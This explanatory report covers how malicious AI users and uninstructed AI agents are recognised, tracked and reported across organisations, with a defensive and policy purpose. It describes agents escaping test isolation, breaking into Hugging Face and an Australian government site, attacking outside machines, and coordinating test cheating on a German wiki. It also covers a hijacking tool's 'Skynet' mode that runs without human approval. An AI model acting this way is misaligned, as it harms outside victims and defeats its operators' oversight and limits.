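### Where banned users go

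The platform behind the virus grant application regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban. Within weeks, its developer was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through other companies, and Anthropic's arrangements with those companies prevented it from keeping the content of the customers' requests.

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool it had ready. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, which should make new accounts more expensive. But GTG-50020 already gets past identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces, so some criminals will presumably get past AI developers' checks too.

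Other attackers use somebody else's account. Software that connects to an AI model identifies itself with an access key, a kind of password that companies sometimes expose by accident in public code. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting 42 organisations linked to European politics and getting into at least 14. In other cases, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. Traffic sent with a stolen key appears to come from a legitimate customer, so banning the account would punish the victim. The developer has to cancel the key instead, and the attacker can switch to another key.

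A user can also respond to one AI developer's safeguards by moving to another's models. The virus platform's developer altered it so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its employees thought had weaker protection.

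Many users rely on several models from the start. The dating app operation used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. Anthropic gave the details to the other AI providers and told Apple and Google about the apps. Each could then act on its own part of the operation, much as the registrar, the cloud company and the bank could in the payroll case.

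OpenAI describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. According to those reports, the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and AI models running on the operation's own computers. OpenAI's ban probably did little more than stop the user from editing reports with ChatGPT, although OpenAI learned a great deal from the account before closing it.

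Malicious users are hardest to cut off from open-weight models, because once somebody has downloaded one, its developer can't see the requests, change the safeguards on that copy or revoke access. Someone banned from a commercial service can switch to the best open-weight model they can run, and lose only the difference in quality. That difference may already be negligible for writing scam messages, but it probably still matters for running an espionage campaign, since attackers are going to a lot of trouble to steal access to commercial models.

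### Would a shared ban list help?

No shared ban list appears to exist. Neither the developers nor the Forum has described one, and the agreement's nine permitted uses don't mention banning a user because another member has banned them. A member can use shared information to look for the same attacker on its own service, then decide for itself what to do.

An automatic list would be faster, but much of the information it could contain is easy to replace or belongs to innocent people. Attackers can change email addresses in minutes, and they often pay with stolen cards. A stolen access key leads back to its rightful owner. Moonshot sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so the people whose words appeared in those accounts did not know they were using Claude. A list of real names would be harder to evade, but a mistake could shut someone out of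 every major AI service at once.

The reseller networks are a better target. Some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying one network can expose several organisations. If developers shared the addresses, payment patterns and sign-up habits that identify a network, each could check them against its own records before closing any accounts. The resellers would open new accounts, just as Aeza moved to a new company after the US Treasury sanctioned it, but they would have to do so with several developers at once.

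## How could a harmful AI system be recognised from one network to the next?

An AI developer can link two banned accounts through their payment records or their prompts. A company attacked by an AI agent sees much less, usually some addresses, commands and any files the agent leaves behind. If a furniture maker stops an agent on Monday, it would like to tell a lamp manufacturer how to recognise the same agent on Tuesday. By then the agent may be using another address and new scripts, and its phishing emails may share no sentences with Monday's.

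Blocking the model behind a malicious agent is rarely a good response, because the model that writes one customer's malware may also be checking invoices for thousands of others. If one in 10,000 agents running on a model is malicious, blocking the model cuts off 9,999 harmless agents for each malicious one. The victim also often can't tell which model the agent was running on.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to instances of a system, such as one chat session with Claude. It compares them to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. Most AI agents have no such identifier, so defenders have to recognise them from whatever evidence they can find.

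### What a match would prove

| Identifier | Who can see it | What a match suggests | How easily it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | The site the agent contacts | The traffic came through the same connection | In seconds |
| Access key | The AI provider | The same customer is paying | At once, if the attacker has a spare |
| Account | The AI provider | The same registered customer | In minutes or days, depending on identity checks |
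| Hash of the model's weights | Whoever holds the file | The same release of the same model | With any edit to the file |
| Recurring instructions | Whoever runs the model | The same attack tool | Rewording is easy, rebuilding the tool less so |
| Behaviour | The victim | Similar methods | Slowly, but unrelated attackers may share it |
| Signed identity | Any site the agent contacts, if it signs | The sender holds a particular secret key | In minutes, but a new key has no track record |

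The customer billed for an access key's use may be a victim. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the security company Pillar Security uncovered a marketplace that resold unauthorised access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent off, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Two unrelated buyers could use the same key, and one attacker could use a dozen different keys.

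*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a hash of a model's weights (the file of trained parameters) as a partial identifier, because all agents started from the same release share it. The hash could help someone search a computer for copies of a model, but a website can't calculate it from the requests it receives. Slightly retraining an open-weight model, or compressing it to run on a cheaper machine, also changes the hash.

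### The "Skynet" instructions

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec was running a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. An attack tool connected to it and sent the full set of instructions it would have sent to a real model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), which quotes Symantec's October report, explains that the tool looks for publicly accessible AI models and uses them to plan break-ins. The models' owners pay for the computing, while the attackers stay anonymous and avoid account bans. In a mode the attackers called "Skynet", the model was supposed to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking for human approval.

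The honeypot captured about 74 tool definitions, which describe the programs a model can use and how to use them. A day later, a request from a different address delivered a script for installing cryptocurrency-mining software. The honeypot recorded everything it received without running any of it.

Defenders could share the addresses, the script and the tool definitions from these records. The addresses were probably the least useful, since the attackers rotated them. The script was more useful. It hid the mining program in a file called .trace, in folders belonging to go2rtc, a program that streams video from cameras, so owners of camera servers can look for that file, at least until the attackers rename it. AI providers could search their traffic for the tool definitions, which would take the attackers more work to replace.

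TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* presents the thefts and the mining as things the agent did, but the honeypot captured only instructions, not results. The article also notes that Symantec did not say how many attackers or victims there were. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, a short Russian summary of The Register's coverage, says Symantec had no evidence that anyone had used the tool in large real-world attacks.

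Symantec's honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses between its set-up and the report's publication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. That figure covers all outside traffic, not just the Skynet campaign. Most of it came from scans for exposed models and configuration files, and from attempts to use stolen keys. The total doesn't look unusual, since Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a similar decoy that handled more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23 percent of which specifically targeted AI.

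Symantec could read the instructions only because its decoy had taken the model's place. The victim of a break-in usually can't read them. Sysdig, a cloud security company, documented an attack in May 2026 in which the agent's model ran elsewhere, so Sysdig could observe the agent's actions but not the model itself.

The owner of a hijacked model may have the agent's instructions, while the victim has only the commands the agent ran. Neither can match the instructions to the commands without the other's records. If they compare logs, they might find that a script the model wrote at 14:02 appeared on the victim's server at 14:03.

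### When two attackers use the same tools

A hash of the Skynet tool list would stop matching if the attackers renamed a single tool. It would be better to measure how much two lists overlap:

`overlap = tools on both lists / tools on either list`

Suppose a new version kept 64 of the 74 tools and added five. The overlap would be 64/79, or 81 percent, which is high enough to be worth an analyst's attention. Two lists written independently would probably share only a few common names.

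Even a perfect match between two lists of tools may only mean that two people downloaded the same software. On 19 March 2026, somebody sent an exposed model the full toolset of HexStrike AI, according to Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. HexStrike is open source and lets an agent use more than 150 security tools. Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers, now includes it among its packages. The same list could therefore come from two criminals who have never met, or from a tester the target hired.

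How much a match proves depends on how often the same feature appears in unrelated attacks. If one operation's attacks always share the feature, then

`new odds = old odds / share of unrelated attacks with the feature`

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the same people carried out two attacks. If both attacks used a public toolset that appears in one in 20 unrelated attacks, the odds rise to 1 to 5, or about a 17 percent chance. If both used a private toolset that appears in only one in 100,000, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1.

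Publishing the private toolset would let other attackers copy it, perhaps to get someone else blamed, which would make later matches less convincing. This is a reason to share instructions within a closed group first, even though AI providers outside the group would then have nothing to search for.

### Signs of AI in an intruder's behaviour

In September 2026, attackers who had broken into a US retailer changed how they worked from one day to the next. On 22 September they typed commands averaging about 45 characters, made three typing errors in 110 actions, and ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. The next day they submitted around 50 scripts in roughly two hours, with a median length of more than 500 characters and no typing errors. Some scripts began with comments that stated a hypothesis, cited earlier results and revised a previous conclusion.

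Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* concludes with high confidence that the attackers had started using AI, but with only moderate confidence that a person was passing output to an AI tool and pasting its commands back. The evidence for the second conclusion was timing. Commands were always at least seven seconds apart, and pauses of two to eight minutes preceded changes of strategy. Symantec couldn't identify the model or the service.

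These signs would be of limited help in recognising the same attackers elsewhere. The scripts labelled their results in a way common in AI-written code, so the labels would match many unrelated attacks. The style of the comments also changed during the intrusion, which may mean the attackers used more than one model.

Symantec found links between the attack on the retailer and two earlier intrusions through files and infrastructure. A server used against the retailer had also been used in an intrusion at another organisation in August. Neither earlier intrusion showed signs of AI, so a defender searching only for AI-written scripts would have missed the connection.

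The files an agent leaves behind may be more distinctive than its style. *Innovation Hub*, the research page of the AI security company HiddenLayer, includes a technical guide to artifacts from AI agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A honeypot can also test whether a visitor is an AI agent. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server that measured how quickly visitors responded to text designed to influence a language model, which an ordinary script would ignore. In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one agent per million attempts. That rate is surely out of date, because Symantec alone has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026. The test can help separate agents from simple scripts, but it wouldn't show whether any two of the eight were the same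 agent.

### How an agent can sign its requests

An operator can also make its agent recognisable by having it sign its web requests. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a standard for this under the name Web Bot Auth.

Suppose the lamp manufacturer uses an AI agent to order parts from suppliers' websites. The manufacturer first creates two mathematically linked keys, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard location on its website. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) defines the directory's format and a header, Signature-Agent, that helps a site find the directory.

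When the agent contacts a supplier, its software chooses which parts of the request to protect and signs them with the private key. It sends the signature together with a list of what the signature covers. A simplified list might look like this:

`("@authority" "signature-agent");created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;keyid="lamp-1"`

The first item is the supplier's domain, so nobody can reuse the signature at a different site. The second is the header that leads to the public key. The two times, in seconds since the start of 1970, make the signature valid for one minute. The last item identifies the key.

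The supplier's website then fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has altered a protected part of the request or signed it with another key. If it passes, the supplier knows that the sender had the lamp manufacturer's private key. TinyFish, which makes web agents, points out that a valid signature doesn't establish whether the sender is trustworthy.

Now suppose the agent starts guessing passwords on the supplier's customer portal. The supplier can refuse the key and report it to its ISAC, and every member can then refuse it too. The block works even if the agent moves to another address, and it doesn't affect the lamp manufacturer's other traffic. The supplier also knows to call the lamp manufacturer, which probably has no idea what its agent is doing and would want to switch it off.

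Signing is therefore most useful against uninstructed agents, whose operators usually have no reason to hide. Criminals can leave their requests unsigned, or sign them under a newly registered domain and replace the key when sites start refusing it. Spammers also sign their messages with DKIM, a similar system that email has had for years.

A site could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but it would first have to distinguish that traffic from people using browsers, and it would shut out harmless software whose developers haven't adopted the standard. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the idea of having agents use separate channels, which would make it easier for sites to require identifiers. As a more modest approach, sites could give more access to signed agents with a good record. An operator would then lose valuable access if sites refused its key.

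### How many agents should share a key?

If an AI company signs all its customers' requests with one key, a site that refuses the key blocks every customer, just as blocking a shared internet address blocks everyone who uses it. A separate key for each customer would make blocks more precise, but websites could use it to track that customer from site to site.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) offers a possible compromise by suggesting a way to map between global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, and local ones, which have meaning only within one organisation's domain. An AI company could sign with a key that everyone recognises and add a session number that only it can interpret. The supplier could then complain about session 4417, and the company could stop that customer's agent without revealing who the customer was. This works only if the company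 responds to complaints. Otherwise, sites may have to refuse its key altogether.

Some researchers want identifiers to reveal more. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes unique identifiers that could link an action to an agent and its user, developer and deployer, with further information on an "agent card". But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* does not settle when an identifier should be traceable to the user, and notes that attackers might use identifiers to target particular agents and the people behind them.

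The IETF's draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (May 2026) makes a narrower proposal, in which an operator would publish its agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. A site has to take the purpose on trust, but it can easily check the rate. If the card lists one request a second and the agent sends 50, something has gone wrong, even if the operator hasn't noticed.

Companies have started using Web Bot Auth before the standard is finished. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025. Cloudflare checks signatures in its security products, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. The check doesn't validate nonces, random values that can stop someone from resending a copied request. Cloudflare instead recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, which limits how long a copy would work.

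According to the same post, the working group aimed to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but it was still revising its draft in September. The September version, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (Meunier and Major, 2026), expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

### MITRE ATLAS and formats for sharing

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and a counterpart to ATT&CK. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, it grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 a month later, and an update in February 2026 added more techniques involving agents.

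ATLAS is available as a data file that software can read, and since October 2025 the file has included the strength of the evidence for each technique. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A security team with little time could start with the realized techniques.

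The Skynet tool would need entries from both the ATLAS and ATT&CK catalogues. ATLAS covers the hijacking of somebody's AI model, but the break-ins that the model then plans mostly use ordinary techniques from ATT&CK. Neither catalogue can show that two attacks came from the same agent, because many agents use the same techniques.

Because of this overlap, interrupting one common technique may stop several kinds of attack. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

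MITRE also set up a system to collect AI incident reports. MITRE (2024) lists 15 partners, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the financial industry's ISAC, and says the project added case studies to ATLAS. By November 2025, ATLAS had 42 case studies in total. They are useful for planning defences, but defenders need something closer to a feed to recognise an agent that moves to a new victim overnight.

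STIX, the format the furniture maker's analyst used, can describe part of the Skynet evidence, including the addresses, the mining script's hash and the .trace file. But version 2.1 has no standard object for a prompt or a list of an agent's tools. Groups can define their own extensions, but these help only recipients whose software supports them.

Analysts can also share a rule for recognising a prompt instead of the prompt itself. NOVA, a free tool that security researcher Thomas Roccia released in 2025, lets analysts write rules that search prompts for particular words or similar meanings, or that use a language model to judge the text. One AI provider could run another's rule on its own traffic without either handing over its customers' conversations. STIX indicators can include rules written in other detection languages, so existing feeds could in principle distribute NOVA rules. The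 providers would still have to agree on a rule language and test each rule for false positives, since a security teacher's prompt may closely resemble a criminal's.

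## How well did warnings travel when AI agents reached outside systems in 2026?

A rule for recognising an AI agent is useful only if it gets from someone who has seen the agent to someone who can stop it. In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their agents had entered other organisations' systems or posted messages on their websites. These agents were uninstructed (the press often says "rogue"), meaning that they took harmful actions their operators had not asked for. The operators could switch them off, but first somebody had to notice what the agents had done and work out whose they were.

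### Hugging Face and OpenAI in July

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and some of the agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. From 9 to 13 July they used an account on another company's service to store credentials and other files, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, according to a technical report by OpenAI.

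Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system that had taken many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had told the police and knew which credentials and datasets the intruder had reached, but not which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

Hugging Face's analysts had first tried to study the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers, and within hours finished work that would usually take days. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but if OpenAI was one of them, its filters blocked the analysis of evidence about its own agents.

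OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. Neither company realised that the intruder was OpenAI's.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the break-in. It had also found the outside account, as well as the name of an OpenAI server. That connected the two investigations, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

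OpenAI and Hugging Face differed in their first public accounts of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Another company checking its own systems for the same attack would have had to look for all three.

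### What an earlier exchange could have changed

If Hugging Face had mentioned the server name when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, OpenAI could have recognised its own server that day instead of three days later. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, where the agents' intrusion had ended on 13 July. But other agents were still active inside OpenAI, and OpenAI might have stopped the tests before 19 July, when those agents took control of more of its infrastructure and set up connections that could have exposed part of it to the internet. However, Hugging Face may not have found the server name by 17 July, or known whose server it was.

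Hugging Face also had no particular reason to suspect OpenAI. A victim in that position could confidentially send its indicators to every major AI developer and ask each to search its own logs. The Frontier Model Forum could pass on such a request, but Hugging Face wasn't on the membership list the Forum published in May. The company that hosted the outside account could have helped too, though it probably had little reason to look at one customer's files until somebody complained.

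OpenAI would have had to act on its own earlier evidence to protect Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents probing the research network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had also gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline and fixed some of its weaknesses, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. The agents broke into Hugging Face within a week.

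OpenAI did send one warning quickly. On 6 July, a day after finding the damage, it reported the flaw in the service to JFrog, which makes the software. Security teams have reported software flaws for decades and know what to write and whom to send it to. OpenAI had no comparable routine for warning outsiders that its agents were ignoring their limits, and in early July it had no reason to warn Hugging Face in particular.

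OpenAI later let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. According to Redwood Research, they found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI set the terms of the review. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the reviewers had a few days on site and looked at roughly one week of activity, which left out the separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company for continued access and may not want to jeopardise it.

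### Message boards on other people's websites

On 4 September a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective, reported that AI agents had been using DseWiki, a German programming wiki, to swap answers and tips for cheating on tests. The group found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

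The wiki's moderators had noticed long before that and had begun deleting the pages in June. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had found out and shut the agents down. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them, but acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode.

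Other people used the evidence within hours of its publication. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the group's data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the odd names and phrases that OpenAI's agents reused. He and other volunteers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Bianco would probably have ranked names and phrases as easy to change, but nobody had edited the old posts, so searches could still find them months later.

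One of the sites was a high-school chemistry wiki, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. Agents also left traces at Vanderbilt University, whose public web statistics showed them requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that those statistics also displayed somebody's access key for an FBI crime-data site. The crime data was public, but the key's owner would presumably want to replace the key.

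Most of the volunteers' finds were only a handful of posts, and many are still unconfirmed. Most of the new sites had no known link to any company when Axios reported on them. The volunteers could read what the agents wrote, but they would need the operator's logs to confirm who ran the agents.

OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived. EU rules require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe, according to Nolan. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. The contrast is weak evidence for compulsory reporting, because OpenAI may have told the Commission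 only after Reuters published its story.

### An email to an Australian agency

On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got around blocks on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files. OpenAI says these contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI discovered the incident in August while reviewing its agents' behaviour. On 10 September it emailed the public mailbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. That was 84 days after the agent first got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

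OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to notice, depending on when in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days to write. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI did need to check the facts, but it could have first sent a short notice marked as unconfirmed, much as the furniture maker's analyst can attach a low confidence score to an indicator. The agency could then have saved its logs while OpenAI investigated.

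The warning also moved slowly after it arrived. Staff checked the mailbox, which often received hoaxes, once a day. Services Australia took another five days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. If Services Australia also kept its logs for 90 days, it would have had six days left to save the first day's logs when OpenAI's email arrived, and one day left when it told the centre.

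### The case that Anthropic's first review missed

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had reached outside systems during tests. The scan missed a fourth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. During a hacking exercise in January, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It then attacked somebody else's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and changed settings. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

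Anthropic had used an AI agent for the scan because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, so at least six months passed before it could tell the machine's owner.

Anthropic's decision to publish early was reasonable, because waiting for a complete review would have delayed warnings about the three incidents it had already found. But readers should treat the count from a quick review as a minimum. Anthropic might have found the fourth incident much later if it had not been preparing to show its transcripts to outsiders.

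### Manifold Security's ledger

Manifold Security, a company that specialises in AI security, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026 it contained 59 incidents, which took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

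A warning that takes 70 days would be useless against a phishing site that lasts 20 hours. But the targets of AI agents can still use a late warning to look for stolen credentials or changed settings, if they still have their logs. Other developers can use it to check whether their own agents behave the same way.

Few of the disclosures contained enough detail for such a check. Only 24 percent (about 14 incidents) fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent (about seven) named the exact model and version. Without the version, a company that runs agents on the same developer's models can't easily tell whether the problem affects its own agents.

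Manifold sells security for AI, so it has an interest in drawing attention to these incidents. It can count only the ones that became public, which probably makes the median too low. An incident that began on 1 September could be in the ledger by 30 October only if somebody disclosed it within 59 days, and incidents that companies never disclose have no delay to measure. On the other hand, the Hugging Face breach prompted at least two developers to search their old tests, which would have brought some unusually old incidents to light. Developers who now monitor their agents more closely may disclose new incidents sooner.

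Other counts differ, evidently because people don't agree on what counts as an incident. Mitiga's co-founder wrote in TechRadar that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, but put the real number at more than 80 and estimated that about half had affected an outside party. The co-founder also wrote that Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May.

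### Proposals for faster warnings

The first proposal came on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations including Nvidia, published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft, members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and affected organisations would get timely notice. SAFE could then publish reusable lessons, such as detection rules, and no single vendor would control its findings. The backers were still inviting others to help write the rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

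Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes a report when an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it. But a developer's report of a near miss would mostly help its competitors, so members may be tempted to use others' reports without contributing their own, even if their reports stay confidential.

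OpenAI published its disclosure rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide what happens next. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

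Cases that affect a third party go on the slow track, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware. The public could therefore hear within days about a model that hid its own mistakes, but might wait months to hear about one that entered a government website. OpenAI has good reason to delay publication, since an early announcement could draw attackers to a weakness the victim hasn't fixed, but this doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the victim. OpenAI released six reports with the framework, but none covered the Medicare case, which it had known about since August.

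Before OpenAI published the framework, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events. OpenAI has since said it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government and wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers and regulators, according to The Indian Express.

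*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's rules, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside is affected. It recommends that developers set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, coordinate with affected parties and share details with the public as early as feasible. Such a channel would have given the wiki's moderators somewhere to write in June. Reports to NIST and the NSA are voluntary and cover both incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

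What OpenAI found on 5 July would almost certainly have counted as a control incident. If the practices had existed and OpenAI had followed them, it might have told NIST and the NSA before the Hugging Face break-in. The agencies could not have predicted the target, but they might have asked whether it was safe to resume the tests two days later. Under the practices, senior leaders should also be satisfied with the risks before tests resume, but that safeguard would have been weak here because the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

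Besides working on national standards for developers' incident reports, the White House's AI task force discussed on 12 November how infrastructure companies could report vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA. The 2015 Act already protects some of that reporting, as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

| | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Protection for whoever reports |
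|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (August proposal) | Organisations that take part | The exchange and affected organisations | "Timely" | Confidentiality |
| OpenAI's framework (September) | OpenAI, after an employee flags a case | The public | 6 or 12 business days, with no limit for complex cases | None beyond existing law |
| Federal practices (October) | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Affected parties, the government and the public | Public details as early as feasible | None beyond existing law |
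| Task force (November discussion) | AI developers and infrastructure companies | Not announced | Not announced | Under discussion for infrastructure companies |

None of these sets a deadline in days for warning a victim. The EU's deadlines are compulsory, but those reports go to the EU's AI Office, so filing them would not by itself have warned Services Australia. Developers could be given a short limit for sending a first private notice, perhaps two or three days after they have good reason to think their agent entered somebody's system. That would address the second of OpenAI's delays in the Medicare case, but it would not shorten the first, because a developer can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

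### What the October practices leave to victims

The main criticism of the October practices is that they address developers and leave out victims. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and Mitiga's co-founder wrote in TechRadar on 3 December that none of the known victims was doing that when an agent reached its systems. The article advises potential victims to keep their logs for longer, to store them where an agent can't alter them, and to make sure AI developers know whom to contact. It also points out that a developer can cancel only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to cancel its own and then look for anything the agent left behind.

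Mitiga may gain business if more companies prepare for such incidents. The criticism is also a little harsh, because the practices do tell developers to notify victims and accept reports from them. But the Australian case supports the criticism, since part of the delay came after OpenAI's email arrived.

The practices also exclude agents that an attacker has manipulated, for example with instructions hidden in a web page, because they count those agents' actions as instructed. This distinction helps a developer decide whether its own model was at fault. But a victim usually can't tell whether the agent was instructed, and needs the same warning either way.

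According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main incident response handbook to cover AI and to examine how organisations should share technical evidence about AI incidents. The update may include a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

That guidance could name the victim's national response team as the default recipient for a copy of any warning. An unexpected email from an AI company saying its own agent has broken in looks a lot like a hoax, and a small organisation may have no security team to check it. The national team could confirm the sender more easily and would probably know whom to call. If OpenAI had copied its email to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the centre would have had the warning five days earlier.

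## Can a harmful AI system be removed once it is running on shared networks?

The operators in the 2026 incidents could switch off their agents once they understood what the agents were doing. They controlled the accounts and the computers, and none of them wanted the intrusions to continue. Removal is harder when operators lack that control or want the agent to keep running. A developer can stop a model on its own servers. If an agent runs on rented computers, somebody has to persuade the hosting company to shut it down. If it runs on hijacked computers, thousands of owners may each have to remove it. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

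### On the developer's own servers

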